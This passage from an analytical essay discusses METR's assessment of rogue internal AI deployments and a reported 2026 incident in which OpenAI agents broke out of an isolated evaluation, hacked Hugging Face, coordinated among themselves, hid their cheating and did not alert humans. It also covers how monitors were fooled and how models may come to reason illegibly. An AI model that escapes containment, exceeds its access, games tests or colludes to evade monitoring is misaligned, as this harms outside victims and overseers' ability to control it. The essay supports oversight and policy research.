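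METR's definitions avoid most of this problem because they describe conduct. An investigator can establish from records and interviews whether anyone knew about or permitted a deployment, without deciding whether an agent has intentions. Deceptiveness also refers to steps the agent took. Overreach is harder to define by conduct because its definition includes the word "knowingly". In the GPT-3.5 case, though, the agent mentioned the instruction in its written reasoning before departing from it. "Knowingly" can mean just that, but the label is then only as reliable as the written reasoning.

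Seth's description doesn't fit the GPT-3.5 case, because a human had told the agent to use a different model. It is true only in the broader sense that humans designed the training and scoring. Catalini's point is consistent with the account above, which explains the behaviour as a result of training without assuming malice.

There is also a practical case for intentional language. Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance: treating something as if it had intentions because this helps to predict what it will do. Saying that a chess program is trying to protect its king is more informative than saying that it is multiplying numbers. Goedecke adds that such language excuses nobody, just as a company would still be responsible if its interns hacked another firm. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*,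 calls “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism but concedes that it is hard to find other words for some of what agents do.

The critics are right that "rogue" has one misleading connotation, that the agent has rebelled against its training. In most of METR's incidents, the agents seem to have taken what they learned in training too far.

### From cheating to lasting power

Trying to escape human control is very different from cheating on a task. METR's search for evidence that agents would try to escape included companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour and experiments with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

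Such tests call for caution, partly because models may recognise them. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger written signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often. It may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without writing that down.

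The absence of known power-seeking in real use is therefore more informative than a good result on an artificial test. Agents in early 2026 hid their actions clumsily, so if many of them had been trying to gain lasting power, someone would probably have caught a few. Rare or unmonitored attempts could still have escaped notice.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* offers a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. It distinguishes a "classic schemer", an AI with a long-term goal that requires control over the world, from a "fitness-seeker", which wants to do well in training and evaluations. Fitness-seekers are safer in several ways. People can often easily give them what they want. Each one cares about its own current task, so it has little reason to help other copies of itself with theirs. They also tend to misbehave early and visibly, because they want a high score on the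 current task and have little reason to wait.

For METR's question, this suggests that a task-focused agent has a motive to start a small rogue deployment but little motive to keep it running after the task ends. This is less reassuring for tasks that last weeks, because the agent would have reason to protect its extra resources throughout.

Redwood Research also warns that such motives may not stay limited. One copy of a model might acquire a more ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared memory or a rogue deployment. The essay calls its analysis speculative and describes this route as the most plausible path to direct catastrophe from internal deployment "among implausible options". In July 2026, soon after the essay appeared, some of the agents that Cotra studied risked their own scores to help the group,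 although many of them believed they had already failed. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the essay's assumption that agents have little reason to help one another.

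## The verdict, the responses and the events that followed

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR explained in a longer statement, quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or made one survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the coming months, and in the longer statement it added the condition "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring".

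Both halves of the verdict are narrow. In the first, METR judged that agents could have started a small rogue deployment, but did not claim that any had. The second applies to a company that is already looking for the deployment, or has found it and treats stopping it as urgent. Neither half covers a medium-sized deployment that nobody suspects, so the verdict offers little reassurance about one.

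### Where the reassurance comes from

Agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small deployment. They could do the engineering, more computing power would help them with almost any task, and monitoring had gaps. For a robust deployment, METR based its verdict on the agents' lack of means, rather than on the absence of known power-seeking or the strength of the companies' monitoring.

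According to METR, the human tester in the exercise inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. A person can plan privately, whereas the models METR examined had to write out any difficult plan. Because of this limit, the same monitoring was much stronger against a model than against a human.

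The protection came mainly from the models' weakness at strategy and stealth and their need to plan in writing. A new model could change either, even if the company's security stayed the same.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reads the report similarly. He calls the models' inability to exploit one gap in monitoring "a pretty thin defence", and argues that a model good enough to replace Anthropic's staff could also plan properly for keeping secrets. His argument is reasonable for strategy, which research and concealment both require, but less certain for stealth, because an agent could become a good researcher without much practice at avoiding investigators.

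### The case for compulsory assessment

Some coverage overstated METR's verdict. 80,000 Hours told its audience that AI models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity for minimal rogue deployments at all four companies, omitting METR's qualifier "plausibly". Futurism's article was more cautious than its headline and reported that METR's researchers did not yet see reason for alarm.

Secure AI Now's newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that nearly every AI bill in the US Congress concerns testing models before public release, even though companies use their most capable models internally first, often for months. Agents used internally often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that imposed strict requirements for human oversight of their actions. No federal framework requires companies to undergo independent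 assessment of these risks.

Secure AI Now therefore wants Congress to require the cooperation that METR had to request from companies. It points out that only four companies took part in the pilot, and that they could redact information and leave without announcing it. It compares AI with nuclear technology, for which the United States set up a regulator with the power to inspect facilities and see proprietary information. METR wants periodic outside assessment throughout the industry, and said a robust and independent practice of it is "among the most valuable concrete steps" developers and policymakers can take.

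A law could stop companies from dropping out without saying so, and it could bring in companies that would never volunteer. But it couldn't give assessors reliable methods. They are still working out what to measure at AI companies, whereas a nuclear inspector can check a plant against established engineering standards. That is a reason to write the law so that methods can change, but assessors would still need access.

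In July 2026, six House members from both parties introduced a similar proposal, a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to independent security audits, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. METR's company-wide approach covers the permissions and monitoring that determine opportunity, but auditors who examined only the models would miss them. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

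### The Hugging Face attack

The lawmakers were reacting to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. The Decoder reports that on 9 July OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, began breaking out of an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

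Chris Painter, METR's president, later testified to the US Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

OpenAI at first indicated that the agents had wanted to cheat on the evaluation. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* reports that METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI brought in to investigate, found something slightly different. The agents already had a way to cheat, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to obtain the source code of the software that would grade them, though their motives varied and were sometimes unclear. Painter said the agents also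 spent days trying to conceal their cheating. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal.

Many researchers were surprised by how closely the agents worked together. The agents took on different roles, with one leading the attack, and passed information to later agents. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR he would have expected them to be more selfish and more willing to report each other.

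This matters for monitoring because companies use their own models to watch their agents, and Secure AI Now notes that METR's report had warned of collusion between monitors and agents. The attack makes it harder to defend the companies' earlier view that collusion was not yet an issue. It doesn't prove that such collusion would happen, because an agent that fails to volunteer information is different from a monitor that a company has instructed to report misbehaviour.

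### Was it a rogue deployment?

METR's definition of a rogue deployment depends on human knowledge and permission. On a strict reading, the 10,000 agents were an authorised deployment in which some agents did unauthorised things, because OpenAI had started them and knew that an evaluation was under way. On a looser reading, the group that formed on the message board was itself a rogue deployment, because nobody had set it up, approved its aims or known what it was doing.

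The strict reading fits the definition better, since METR was concerned with agents that run without anyone's knowledge, and OpenAI had launched all of these runs. Evidence that agents had started further copies, or had kept running on machines that nobody had assigned to them, would settle the question in favor of the other reading. NPR reports that agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but that OpenAI has given few details about this and involved no external investigators in that part. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, lists as one unanswered question whether a developer's agents have ever "set up a rogue deployment", inside or outside the company.

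The setting also differs from the one that most concerned METR, in which agents do everyday work for staff and inherit their permissions. The agents in July were in a cybersecurity test, so hacking was close to their assigned task, and it was also one of their greatest strengths. But OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and they should have had much less access than a staff member's agent. The test also ran without the restrictions of a public product. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This supports METR's decision to look at what happens inside companies, since a test of the public product would have shown far less of the behaviour.

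### What the attack shows about detection

OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, the attack was over and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The delay is consistent with the second half of METR's verdict, because the verdict described earlier agents and OpenAI wasn't investigating its own for most of that week. Once it knew, OpenAI was able to act, and NPR reports that it encrypted and stored away the internal model that had taken part. But the attack shows how much the verdict depends on the condition of "active investigation". Hundreds of agents did serious damage before any investigation of them began, without needing to be robust.

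The tester at Anthropic had estimated that catching a misaligned model there would take days to weeks. The delay at OpenAI falls within that range, although the two companies' systems differ. He also expected that Anthropic could reverse most sabotage. That is realistic for its own code, but OpenAI could not undo a break-in at another firm in the same way.

NPR reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environments over several months of 2026. Another group of researchers concluded that agents from what was probably a separate swarm had been on the open internet since May, using a German website as a message board. They also concluded that OpenAI appeared to know about this activity and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's questions about the website. If the researchers are right, the failure in that case was how OpenAI responded to what it knew, whereas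 METR's verdict assumes that a company will try hard to shut down a rogue deployment once it finds one.

METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring at the company from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Embedded testers have now found serious gaps at both companies they entered, so the weaknesses at Anthropic were probably not unusual.

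Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's report and joined the investigation, compared the attack with incidents six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company itself. The figure is her impression. The attackers' coordination and concealment support it, because METR had judged agents in early 2026 to be weak at strategy and stealth. But most of the attackers seem to have been after software that graded a test, and they left a huge written record for investigators, which both count against it. The hack of OpenAI's own infrastructure is most relevant to her scenario. Kokotajlo and other researchers consider it much more concerning than the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it is the part outsiders know least about.

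### The call for root-cause investigations

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents colluded, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. Investigators would also look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

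The second part matters because a company can close the gap that agents used without addressing their motive, and the next group of agents would then look for another gap. METR wants investigators to have access to the models, their training data and complete transcripts, and to be able to interview staff. It accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner.

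The review of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this. OpenAI shared limited data, and the investigators called their own work brief. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to analyse the attack. Tom's Guide reports that METR has also begun investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems.

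Companies have little legal duty to disclose such events. California requires them to report "critical" incidents, but according to NPR, the OpenAI incidents don't meet the threshold. By September, more than 15 states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack.

### The Senate hearing

Painter testified on 30 September before a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. He warned that agents act so quickly and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI to monitor AI. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked government and companies to publish more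 about the capabilities of the most advanced models, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour.

Several senators supported more public reporting, but the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, focused on making AI developers liable for harm, as makers of faulty products are. The two approaches complement each other, since a victim can't sue over an incident that stays secret, and Hugging Face did not at first know whose agents had attacked it. Liability would do less about a rogue deployment that stayed inside a company and harmed nobody else. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports.

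METR's finding that monitoring was likely to work depended on models reasoning in natural language. In Liu's account, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, when people would lose the ability to follow what AI systems communicate, and he replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully understandable. Partly readable reasoning may still expose a plan, but monitoring it offers weaker protection, and Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical solution.

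### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have mainly answered demands for oversight with voluntary commitments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, all four companies in METR's pilot, along with Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable because a company could decide it was no longer morally bound.

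Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The METR team at Anthropic is the most developed example. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. An important difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspection.

Another concern is evaluators' financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR avoids this conflict because it takes no payment for evaluations.

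OpenAI's terms have been tighter. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used an OpenAI device that stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so. These redaction terms were worse than those for METR's Frontier Risk Report, under which METR could at least state whether redactions mattered.

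The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's part resembles METR's study of motive and opportunity. A team of six will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm.

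Thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The criticism about access seems fair, but the first assessments' focus on models during training and internal use is a clear advance.

### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by late November. Its newer work covers some of the same topics. The November assessment concerns the speed of research at one company, Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR said it had not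 examined the model's alignment.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, after METR's assessment window had closed. For Google and Meta, the May report is still METR's latest published assessment of whether their internal agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it running.
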